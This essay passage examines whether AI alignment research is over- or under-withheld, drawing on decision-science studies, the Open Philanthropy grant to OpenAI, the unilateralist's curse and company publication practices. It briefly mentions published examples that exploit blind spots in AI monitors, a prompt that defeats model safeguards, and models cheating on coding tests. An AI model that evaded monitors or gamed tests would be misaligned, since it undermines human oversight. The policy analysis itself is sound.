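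Lack of time and fear of blame could also reinforce each other. A proposal that might help capabilities takes longer to check, so an overworked grantmaker may reject it before others. Grantmakers also receive little public credit to offset possible blame. The former grantmaker wrote that even colleagues elsewhere in the field often do not know who was responsible for an excellent grant.

Rejecting a grant applicant can also lead to more capabilities work. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund knew people who were interviewing for capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they wanted work connected to safety and could find nothing else. The manager suspected that a good fraction of the applicants the fund wanted to support but could not afford would be less likely to join a leading AI company if they received a grant. If one of them later speeds up AI, critics will blame the company or the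 researcher, but probably not the fund.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy has drawn blame for years for a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, of $30 million over three years, which it announced in March 2017. According to the announcement (Open Philanthropy, 2017), the main reason for the grant was a partnership in which Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. The announcement also said that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own. It disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

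Some critics immediately objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* noted that the grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had ever made, and argued that OpenAI drew attention and money away from organizations that worked directly on aligning superintelligence, such as MIRI.

The criticism became more personal as OpenAI grew. In a later forum post, one critic called the grant a terrible decision, named Karnofsky and Christiano as closely involved, and suggested that outsiders should reevaluate potentially every major decision the two had played a part in. The critic said the grant might have sped up AI, made OpenAI look safer than it was, and encouraged people to work there. The critic also pointed out that $30 million would have paid for an organization of MIRI's size for roughly a decade at its 2017 budget, a kind of comparison people rarely make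 until a funder has spent money on something they dislike.

The harm from the grant is as hard to estimate as the spillover from RLHF. Someone who had reviewed messages from the time saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it would most likely have raised money from investors sooner. Another participant answered that more money buys more experiments, each with some chance of a breakthrough that attracts larger investments. A third guessed that people with similar concerns about AI had brought powerful AI six months to three years closer by working at OpenAI. That participant considered the money unimportant by comparison, and still thought the grant had probably been very good because of the influence it bought.

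Most of the grant's benefits, if there were any, are not public. People familiar with the grant said the board seat had led to improvements that confidentiality prevented them from describing. Critics could therefore point to OpenAI's products, while defenders could offer only general assurances. This reverses the usual problem with withheld research, because here the benefits of acting were hidden.

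Judgments of the grant also changed with the news. When OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment, a commenter wrote that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile. That November the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned. The later critic cited his return as evidence that the grant had bought little influence. A defender replied that prediction market odds had made it plausible that Altman would stay away. If he had, the same critic would probably not have called the influence disappointing, even though the 2017 decision would have been just as wise.

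Open Philanthropy's grant was still drawing criticism nine years later, when a commenter on the 2026 recruitment post called it "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. But this is weak evidence that blame leads to withholding alignment research. The grant was general support for a company, so Open Philanthropy could respond to the criticism by avoiding AI companies while continuing to fund risky research. Its successor plans to spend $1 billion on AI in a year, which doesn't suggest that the criticism made it more cautious.

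### Making blame fairer

Sharing a decision spreads the blame. In the 2021 punishment study, people spent about 0.6 units less on punishing someone who shared responsibility with another player who made the same choice. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists several sources of Lightcone Commons' initial funding, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. If a project they all supported went wrong, no single funder would take all the criticism.

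Funders can also let another organization choose which projects to support. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the NSF's safety program, which distributed the money to research projects. The NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals. Critics of a particular project would then have to direct at least some of their complaints at the NSF.

Sharing blame helps only if one supporter is enough for a project to go ahead, not if every committee member has a veto. It can also make people careless, because a funder who expects only a fifth of the blame has less reason to check for spillovers.

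Written reasons make it easier to judge a decision by what people knew at the time. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it set questions for later review, including whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI seemed to be a positive force for reducing risk. Years later, a defender used the announcement to show that the grant's purpose had been influence, not faster progress. But the record had limits. Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking about the grant's size would be prohibitively difficult, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication.

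Funders and labs would need to record rejections and withheld papers with the same care. If they document only what they approve, critics will have even more material about actions and still none about omissions. A few sentences would be enough to record what the project might have achieved, what the decision-maker feared and how likely each seemed. DeScioli's finding about physical evidence suggests that such a record would make people more willing to criticize a bad decision to withhold. Most of these records would have to stay private, so trusted outsiders would need permission to read them.

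Organizations can also protect people whose sensible risks turn out badly. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives researchers a lot of freedom, with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the NIH, which had shorter review cycles and was less forgiving of failure. The institute's researchers produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored newer subjects. Since the two kinds of funding differed in several ways, tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference in results. Failure in biology also mostly meant an experiment that produced nothing useful, whereas a decision about alignment research that turns out badly could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

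In the dispute over the OpenAI grant, one commenter recommended the blameless reviews that Google engineers conduct after an outage. Reviewers assume that everyone acted reasonably on the information they had, and look for what misled them, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Another participant objected that this works when the head of an organization investigates employees, who still answer to somebody, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. A large private funder has no boss outside the organization, and its grantees have good reason not to criticize it. If outsiders also agree not to blame it, very little may be left to discourage careless grants.

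## Missing feedback and neglected opportunity costs

A team that withholds a useful alignment result rarely finds out what the result would have done. This missing feedback doesn't by itself show that teams withhold too much, because capability spillovers from publishing are also hard to measure, as the dispute over RLHF showed. A team will often misjudge a paper's benefit and harm, but if it is as likely to overestimate each as to underestimate it, these mistakes will not bias it toward secrecy.

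Missing information biases an estimate when people fill the gap badly, for instance by counting a benefit or a spillover as zero instead of using the average for similar papers. Psychologists have studied two habits that could make people undercount what they don't see: learning only from the options they try and overlooking alternatives that nobody mentions.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do it again, but will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the "hot stove effect" after this remark. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. If they overrate an option, they keep choosing it and the results eventually correct them, but if they underrate one and give it up, they never discover their mistake. Denrell and March showed that this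 makes people avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

In an invented example, each paper a lab releases has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 5 units of harm, so the expected value of a release is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 units. If the lab stops publishing after its first harmful paper, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of stopping within ten releases. With ten papers to release, it would do 2.6 units of net good on average under this policy, compared with 4 units if it released all ten.

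Publishing is beneficial on average, but the lab's own record can make stopping look wise. There is a 41% chance that the harmful paper is among the first five, in which case the lab's releases so far have done more harm than good. Only further releases would show the average benefit.

The bias can arise even if the lab doesn't stop completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who takes two readings of a quantity that averages zero. If the mean of the two is positive, the learner takes ten more readings, and otherwise only one more. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final estimate is −0.14 on average and falls below zero about 59% of the time, because the later readings dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two readings average +1, ten more bring the expected average down to 0.17, but if they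 average −1, one more brings it up only to −0.67. A funder who makes ten more grants in a field after a good start, but only one more after a bad start, would have the same bias even if they averaged the results correctly.

Bayesian learners, who adjust their beliefs according to how much evidence they have, do better. Denrell proved that their beliefs are correct on average. But when both the quantity and the learners' initial beliefs follow a bell curve, more than half of the learners still end up below that average, balanced by a minority with larger errors in the other direction. So even if most labs were too pessimistic about publishing, this would not show that any of them had reasoned badly.

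The bias reverses if people collect more evidence after a bad start than after a good one. A lab that investigates only its alarming releases will discover which alarms were false, but not which of its apparently harmless papers did damage. It will come to think publishing is safer than it is.

Funders can also lose the ability to judge a field they have stopped supporting. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) presents a model in which each opportunity a decision-maker accepts provides more precise information for judging the next one, and each rejection returns that information to a baseline. A grantmaker who turned down interpretability proposals for several years might similarly be less able to judge new ones, though reading other people's papers would help.

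### When experience makes publishing look too safe

With different numbers, experience misleads people in the opposite direction. Suppose each release has a 99% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 1% chance of doing 200 units of harm. The expected value is about −1, so the lab should publish nothing. But its first 20 releases have an 82% chance of all going well. Releasing is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 0.5%, and the lab would need roughly 600 releases without harm to be 95% confident of that.

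*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people neglect rare losses when they learn from experience. In one problem, students in Israel chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some read the odds. Others learned about the options by clicking two buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who clicked. Each figure comes from only 25 students, but all six problems in the experiment showed the predicted pattern. Those who clicked typically did so only about 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

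Hertwig and colleagues used the same idea to explain why parents and doctors disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen one have a seizure. Likewise, a newcomer to alignment may have read about the race that followed ChatGPT, while a senior researcher remembers 30 papers that caused no trouble. Neel Nanda may be right that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm their papers could do. But experienced researchers would feel just as calm if the harms were rare and very large, so their calm is only weak evidence that publishing is safe.

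Both tendencies can affect the same decision. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) reports an experiment in which 42 students in Kyoto chose 400 times between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, which averages 3.2. The hot stove effect should drive people away from the gamble after it yields nothing, while neglect of rare events should attract them to it, because it gives more points four times out of five. The students chose the gamble 48% of the time, and Fujikawa concluded that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Earlier researchers had found 63% with the same gamble, so the balance between the effects varies.

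Individuals also varied widely around the average. Eight of Fujikawa's 42 students chose the gamble less than 5% of the time, and three chose it more than 95% of the time. A research field could similarly have a sensible average publication rate while some labs release almost nothing and others release almost everything.

Fujikawa noted that neglect of rare events is clearest in experiments that prevent the hot stove effect, for example by showing participants what the other option would have paid. Alignment researchers get some feedback of this kind, because a lab that has stopped publishing can still see what happens to other labs' papers. The hot stove effect should therefore be weak for common kinds of research and stronger for work that only one group does or that everyone has stopped releasing.

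Researchers receive credit for a paper within months, but a spillover may take years to appear, so their early experience of publishing consists mostly of benefits. A prominent early harm could instead make that experience mostly negative.

Teodorescu and Erev found in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* that people explore too little in some settings and too much in others because they respond strongly to the most common result of trying something new. If researchers do the same, they may drop unusual alignment projects too readily, because most fail and only a few matter a great deal. They may also publish too readily, because most papers do no visible harm.

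### Alternatives that nobody mentions

Even without learning anything from experience, people can also undercount forgone progress because it doesn't come to mind. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it gives up. *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, 2009) describes how one of the researchers spent nearly an hour unable to choose between a $1,000 Pioneer stereo and a $700 Sony. When the salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs, the researcher immediately bought the Sony.

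The researchers then tested whether such reminders change people's choices. In the simplest experiment, 150 students imagined finding a DVD they wanted for $14.99. Half of them chose between buying it and not buying it. For the other half, the second option was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases, which means the same thing.

| Choice | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the DVD | 75% | 55% |
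| Cheaper of two iPods, among people who bought one | 37% | 73% |
| Cheaper of two mugs, with real money | 40% | 60% |
| Cheaper of two cell phones | 30% | 47% |

In the cell phone experiment, the reminder was a separate task in which students listed things they would like to buy for about $20.

In another experiment, listing the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing had no significant effect on which one students chose. Only 13% of the students who made lists mentioned other things they could buy, compared with 30% of those who had read that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300. Lab staff asked to list the pros and cons of withholding a paper may therefore still leave out the research it would have made possible.

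Later studies found a much smaller effect. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments totalling about 14,000 observations and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the original experiments, which were clear outliers. With an effect of 0.16, if half of a group would choose an option without a reminder, about 57% would choose it with one. Nearly all of the experiments used hypothetical choices, and more than half were about consumer goods.

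Decisions about public money are closer to those of a research funder. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, asked members of the Swedish public and international experts on health care priorities whether to invest in a health program. Participants were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to invest after a reminder that the money could pay for other health programs. For private purchases, they found no overall effect, because young people showed neglect and older people showed the opposite effect. The three policy studies that Maguire and colleagues reviewed found effects ranging from none to quite large.

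### Whether neglect favors withholding

In all these experiments, people who forgot the alternatives were too willing to accept whatever was on offer. A funder who forgets what else $200,000 could do will approve too many grants, which is the opposite of what 307th's hypothesis requires. Persson and Tinghög likewise warn of artificially high demand for public spending.

Whether neglecting opportunity costs favors withholding or publishing depends on what people are asked to approve. Suppose a lab is considering a rule against publishing anything that might speed up AI. The rule has a stated benefit, but nobody has to mention the student who would have learned from the unpublished papers or the company that would have used a safety method, so neglect favors withholding. If the lab is instead deciding whether to submit a finished paper to a conference next week, staff may forget the benefits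 of waiting, such as the chance to learn more about the paper's dangers, which makes them more likely to publish. The evidence therefore supports 307th's hypothesis better for general policies of secrecy than for decisions about single papers.

Even people who remember both sides may give too much weight to the one that seems more important. In Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, participants first identified pairs of treatments they considered equally good, one better for health and the other less expensive. When they later had to choose, members of the public picked the treatment with the lower health risk 92% of the time, and experts did so 84% of the time. Some alignment researchers may similarly let avoiding harm decide close cases, while others may let progress on alignment decide them.

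### Benefits that are hard to judge alone

People also give less weight to a quality they don't know how to judge. In an experiment in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), students said how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one, an average of $27 compared with $19. Without a comparison, few students knew whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but anyone could judge a torn cover.

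The pattern was similar when students set salaries for programmers. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in the language the job required, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had the better grades, but those who saw both tended to offer more to the one with more experience. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations* (2023), a close replication of a related finding from 1998, mostly succeeded.

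Suppose a draft describes a way to detect deception that also makes training 8% cheaper. Engineers know what an 8% saving is worth, but nobody has a familiar scale for better detection of deception, so a reviewer who sees only this draft may give too much weight to the spillover. In many other drafts, the possible spillover has no number attached. If it is a vague chance that somebody will build a better model in five years, while the lab can easily judge what publication would do for the authors' careers, the same tendency to overweight what is easy to evaluate favors publishing.

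Hsee's results suggest reviewing several drafts together. A committee that compares six methods for detecting deception can see which of them adds most to safety, even if it could not have judged any of them in isolation. The main drawback is some delay while drafts accumulate. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the lab should release any of the drafts.

### Ways to create the missing feedback

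The easiest change is to add a question to the review form about who would go without the result and what they might have done with it. Based on the average in Maguire and colleagues' analysis, this might change a few decisions in every hundred. The form should include equally specific questions about spillovers, because reminding reviewers of only one side could introduce another bias.

A lab that logs its reasons for withholding work could review the log after a year or two. The reviewers should include people who did not make the original decision. Writing an entry might take an hour, but the lab would have to protect the log from theft because it would list the lab's most dangerous ideas. The log would miss ideas that researchers dropped before telling anyone, and no review could reconstruct everything that other people would have built on a withheld result. No AI safety organization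 appears to have published findings from such a log. The nearest examples are informal, such as Thomas Kwa's account of his team's secrecy and the Long-Term Future Fund manager's follow-up on a single case.

Reviewers can learn more from the log if they check whether anyone else has published the same results. Suppose a lab withheld 20 results and other groups published 15 of them within a year. Withholding those 15 delayed any spillovers and the work of other safety researchers by less than a year. If others had published only two, the lab's ideas might have been unusually original or not worth publishing. Reviewers would also miss any results that companies kept private, and they would often have to decide whether two similar results were the same.

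Instead of waiting for other people to rediscover a withheld result, a lab could give an AI agent the question behind the paper and see how close the agent gets. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents this way, but such a test can't show whether an agent would have thought of the question itself. The lab would need to run the model on its own computers, since sending the question to an outside company would reveal part of the secret.

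Forecasts make it harder for people to reinterpret a decision afterward. Before releasing a paper, its authors could estimate the chance that a capabilities paper will use its method within two years, and the chance that another safety group will. Suppose they give each of 20 papers a 30% chance of being used for capabilities, and only one is used that way. If the forecasts were accurate and the papers independent, the chance of one or fewer uses would be less than 1%, so the authors probably overestimate spillovers. Each forecast takes minutes, but somebody has to write precise questions and check the answers years later. Citations can mislead the checker, as the H3 paper showed.

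Most such forecasts can be scored only for papers that the lab releases, so the feedback is again one-sided. An exception is a forecast that another group will publish the same result within 12 months, which can be scored for withheld papers too. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2017, when it published questions for later judging its grant to OpenAI, but no lab is known to have systematically scored its forecasts about alignment papers.

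The most informative method is to release some borderline work at random. Reviewers would set aside results that they consider about equally good to release or withhold, then toss a coin to decide each one. Because the choice wouldn't depend on how earlier releases had turned out, one bad release wouldn't stop the lab from gathering evidence. The lab could then compare the two groups by tracking how often safety and capabilities researchers each used the released results and how soon others found the withheld ones. Economists who study secrecy have had to rely on historical accidents for comparisons like this.

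Tossing a coin loses little on average if the reviewers are right that the results are borderline, but the experiment is testing that judgment, and a lab can't take back a paper that turns out to be dangerous. The lab would have to exclude anything that could plausibly do enormous harm, so the experiment would not show whether it is too cautious about its most important results. The experiment could also easily miss rare harms. If 5% of borderline papers do serious damage, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 released does. Researchers might also object to letting a coin toss determine whether they get credit for a year's work, and small groups would need many years to collect enough results unless they pooled them. No AI safety organization appears to have tried such an experiment.

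## Pressures to publish and what is withheld in practice

Without experiments like these, nobody can rule out that alignment researchers publish too much. Researchers who publish get citations, standing in the field, and a better chance at the next job or grant. They get these rewards even if the paper does more harm than good, so every borderline decision is pushed toward publishing.

Let *R* be the weight an author gives to these rewards, in the same units as the benefit *B* of releasing a helpful result and the harm *H* of releasing a harmful one. The author will publish when *pB* + *R* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than (*H* − *R*)/(*B* + *H*). If *B* and *H* are both 10 and *R* is 4, the author will publish when the chance that the result is helpful is above 30%, instead of 50%.

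Spillovers into capabilities research can increase the career rewards of publishing alignment work. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so a safety method that also makes models cheaper to train may get most of its citations from people who want cheaper training. A hiring committee that counts citations would credit the author for these too.

Newcomers probably feel the most pressure to publish. In a 2024 forum debate about secrecy, one commenter asked how people who don't publish could establish themselves as researchers. Another participant, who mostly defended publishing, found it plausible that in some subfields, researchers worried about AI risk publish too readily because of precedent and habit.

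### Spillovers that nobody notices

Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen applies to publishing. People can see a paper and its citations, but they may not see AI development speed up slightly at a dozen companies. Outsiders could trace H3 back to induction heads because Fu and colleagues published their work and credited the idea. Companies have less reason to do either. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in 2024 that, after ChatGPT's release, leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. If one of these companies used an interpretability result to improve its next model, the researchers who found it might never know.

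Small spillovers are also hard to notice one at a time. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at AI research venues, counted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If each of the 2025 papers brought powerful AI one hour closer, the total would be about 53 days, yet each author could honestly say their own paper made no noticeable difference. The real total could be far smaller, since many papers have no spillover and effects can overlap, but studying the papers individually would not reveal that total.

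### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers can also publish too much even when all of them are careful and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that can each take an action affecting everyone, such as releasing a discovery. Each group judges the action's value with some error and acts if it expects a benefit. The most optimistic group therefore decides for all, and with more groups, at least one is more likely to be badly mistaken.

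Suppose five groups have independently found the same alignment method. Half of such methods would do 1 unit of good if released, and half would do 1 unit of harm. Each group's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the method is harmful, a single group will mistake it for a helpful one 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five will do so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

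The outcome depends heavily on who gets to decide:

| Rule | Helpful methods released | Harmful methods released | Average value per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group can release | Nearly 100% | 58% | 0.21 |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides | 84% | 16% | 0.34 |
| The five groups take a majority vote | 97% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Any one group can veto release | 42% | Nearly 0% | 0.21 |

Perfect judgment would give an average of 0.50. When any group can release a method, the five groups together do worse than one group alone. Giving every group a veto is equally bad, because the most pessimistic group then blocks most of the helpful methods. Bostrom and his coauthors treat this as the same problem in reverse.

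Their historical examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormously powerful chain reaction. At first he decided to tell no one, although he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

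Groups that can talk to one another can pool their evidence or vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the following year. But alignment groups may not know who else has a result, and asking around could spread it.

A group that can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Its decision to release matters only if all the others have held back, so it should ask how valuable the result probably is given that everyone else judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculated thresholds for initiatives whose true values average zero and vary about as much as the groups' errors. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 units, and with four groups only if it is above 1. A simpler rule is to imagine a vote among everyone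 who has the result, and to release it only if a majority would probably agree.

### When the curse justifies caution

This extra caution makes sense when several groups have the same result, judge it independently, and can't undo a release, but makes little sense for an idea that only one group is likely to have. It can also backfire inside an organization where coauthors, managers and lawyers can each already block a paper.

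One group's caution also achieves little if the others ignore the problem. In the example, if one group never releases anything, the chance that a harmful method comes out falls only from 58% to 50%, while that group loses all the credit and feedback it would have gained by publishing.

The curse also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* pointed out that the argument fails when people have different values or hidden incentives. Suppose a university group notices that four AI companies probably know about a method but have not published it. If the companies are protecting a trade secret, their silence is not evidence that the method is dangerous.

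The post itself argues that unilateral action has mostly been good for the world. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule against it would add to a restraint that may be too strong. Another commenter replied that unilateral action could stop being mostly good once a single invention can cause irreversible harm.

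Bostrom and colleagues accept that a bias against acting would weaken their case, but they suspect that this bias is now weak or absent in science, because scientists win prizes for being original and first. Among alignment researchers, omission bias and fear of blame may partly offset the unilateralist's curse, while the rewards for publishing add to it. Nobody has measured their combined effect, so the curse is a good reason to consult others before releasing a risky result, but not to assume that the field as a whole publishes too much.

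### Soares and Leake on keeping research private

In 2023, Nate Soares advised interpretability researchers to keep some of their work private, though his advice depended on how far the field had progressed. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder its growth, which he considered important. But he expected a successful field to produce serious capabilities improvements before it made AI safe, so he thought researchers would need to go private before those improvements arrived. He also wrote that people campaigning for secrecy should first target open capabilities research.

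One commenter thought this advice underestimated the harm of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights. The commenter saw it as a technology that improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, as they have done with PyTorch, a popular software library for building neural networks. The commenter thought that letting every developer look inside their models fairly easily would be worth getting more capable AI six months sooner. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers withdrew, the fastest progress might come from teams that share freely because they expect more capable AI to be aligned automatically.

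In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further, arguing that people should keep nearly all ideas about AI to private conversations among trusted alignment researchers. Many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, so Leake expected them to get more use out of almost any published idea. Even drawing attention to an already public idea could do harm, because not everyone who could use it has noticed it. Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately, and suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

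Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied that it is hard to think of anything that helps capabilities much, and even harder to persuade people to try it. Companies already have more ideas than they can test, so knowing which ones work is the valuable part. Another commenter added that researchers who are too scared to test an insight may keep overestimating it. Secrecy could then make ideas seem more dangerous than they are.

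Leake also thought alignment researchers needed other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers did. The same commenter suspected the opposite. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its error rate falls, but many theories about deceptive AI can't be tested in a similar way, so alignment researchers depend more on criticism from colleagues.

A third reply roughly estimated that at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so even if all safety researchers switched to capabilities, they would speed it up by less than 10%. If they instead stopped publishing and this halved their progress, safety would slow down by 50%. But the two percentages can't be compared directly. If a month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, as Christiano assumed, a 10% speed-up is worse than a 50% slowdown.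 Christiano also assumed that safety work advances capabilities only a tenth as much as direct capabilities work would. If so, the reply is stronger, because the speed-up is below 1% and secrecy does at least five times as much harm as it prevents.

Some commenters tried to design the missing infrastructure for sharing research within a vetted group. One proposed a system that would show every member the title and summary of each post, record who opened the full text, and alert administrators if someone read unusually many posts. Another pointed out that a reader could leak posts by taking screenshots. The first commenter had also argued that any community large enough to compete with the AI companies would attract spies, and that dividing it up tightly enough to keep them out would prevent the lively exchange of ideas it needed.

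In the comments, Leake described the more modest aim of getting people to weigh the effects of publishing instead of publishing by default. Leake also made exceptions for work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals. But Leake's general argument counts any net help to capabilities as bad, however small. One critic noted that a community that tolerates no capabilities progress at all can't discuss AI.

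### Other ways safety work might do harm

Some critics object to certain safety research even if it does not advance AI capabilities. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from problems they overlook. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving it therefore speeds up deployment and leaves less time to work on the problems they overlook. Dai concludes that making an overlooked problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

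Dai acknowledges Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve the obvious problems first to learn how to solve the obscure ones. Another critic expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. If so, solving the obvious problems would do less to speed up deployment, but pointing out obscure ones would also do less good.

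A post on the Effective Altruism Forum applies similar reasoning to accidents. If safety work prevents small, visible failures, companies and governments may see less reason to act before AI becomes able to take over. The post therefore favors funding ambitious alignment research, or ways to verify treaties, over work that AI companies would do anyway to avoid embarrassment. But an early failure can hurt people. The post also acknowledges that small failures may prompt just enough safety work to prevent the larger failures that would have led to regulation.

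*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes a third route. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Without regulation, new safety tests slow down the cautious companies that adopt them, and reckless companies that ignore the tests take the lead. If two companies each need 12 months to develop a model, and a new test adds a month for the cautious one, that company is four months behind after four models. The gap could widen if the leader attracts more investment and uses its better models for research. According to the paper, the weakest step in this argument is the claim that caution slows companies down. Customers and investors may prefer safer products, and a reckless company may lose time repairing its failures.

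Another complaint, made in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, is that describing OpenAI and Anthropic as places to work on safety makes the companies look more careful than they have been.

Dai's argument is a reason to publish evidence of overlooked problems quickly, and perhaps to hold back solutions to the obvious ones. The argument about reckless companies is mainly a case for regulation. If a cautious company invented a safety test and used it, withholding the test would not help. The company would still be slower, and its competitors could not adopt the test even if they wanted to.

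### What AI companies publish

Public counts show no general decline in published safety research. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. However, the category is broader than alignment, and publication counts don't measure how many results authors withheld.

Counts of papers also miss research that companies release in other forms. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face, quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, calls this the "blogification" of research. Anthropic was still publishing alignment results on its *Alignment Science Blog* around mid-2026, including a collection of examples that exploit blind spots in the systems companies use to monitor AI. Someone worried only about misuse might have kept those examples private.

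AI companies have become more secretive about their research in general. The Information reported in June 2026 that leading AI companies were publishing less AI research. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the industry was withholding key information. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which analyzed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, warns that companies are increasingly keeping findings internal. None of these sources shows how much alignment research is being withheld.

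The most detailed account of unpublished safety work is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post based on news reports and conversations with current and former staff. It expresses confidence that leading companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

According to a Financial Times report cited in the post, Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open approach. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at some commercial cost, but that it did not publish everything. The post's author had the impression that Anthropic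 decided case by case and considered the risk of misuse as well as commercial harm.

Accounts differ on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote after working there that most of it was unpublished. Gao replied that OpenAI had published most of its research on extinction-level risks, and that the unpublished work mainly concerned practical dangers. Both could be right, since French-Owen had seen more work on practical dangers such as abuse and hate speech. Gao said he had never met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks, but he had heard of others who were blocked. Former employee Steven Adler said he had been blocked on several projects.

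### Why they keep results private

A company that keeps a safety result private may not be concerned about spillovers. Its motive affects who can use the result and what harm secrecy prevents.

| Reason | Example | Who can still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | A finding about how models learn suggests a better design | Trusted safety researchers, if the team shares it with them |
| Commercial advantage | A method stops models from cheating on coding tests | The company, in its own products |
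| Reputation or legal risk | Staff find a serious flaw and have no solution | The company, if its leaders act on the finding |
| Security | A prompt defeats a released model's safeguards | Staff repairing the safeguards |
| Lack of time | An experiment works but nobody writes it up | The team that ran it |

A company that withholds a method to protect its commercial lead can still use it to build a stronger model, so secrecy may only change who benefits from the capability spillover. Such secrecy is easy to mistake for concern about spillovers, because both keep useful methods from other developers. One OpenAI employee wrote that the company explicitly encourages safety work that also improves capabilities, and that colleagues were generally confused by the idea of avoiding such improvements. By this account, OpenAI would have little reason to withhold results just because they improve capabilities.

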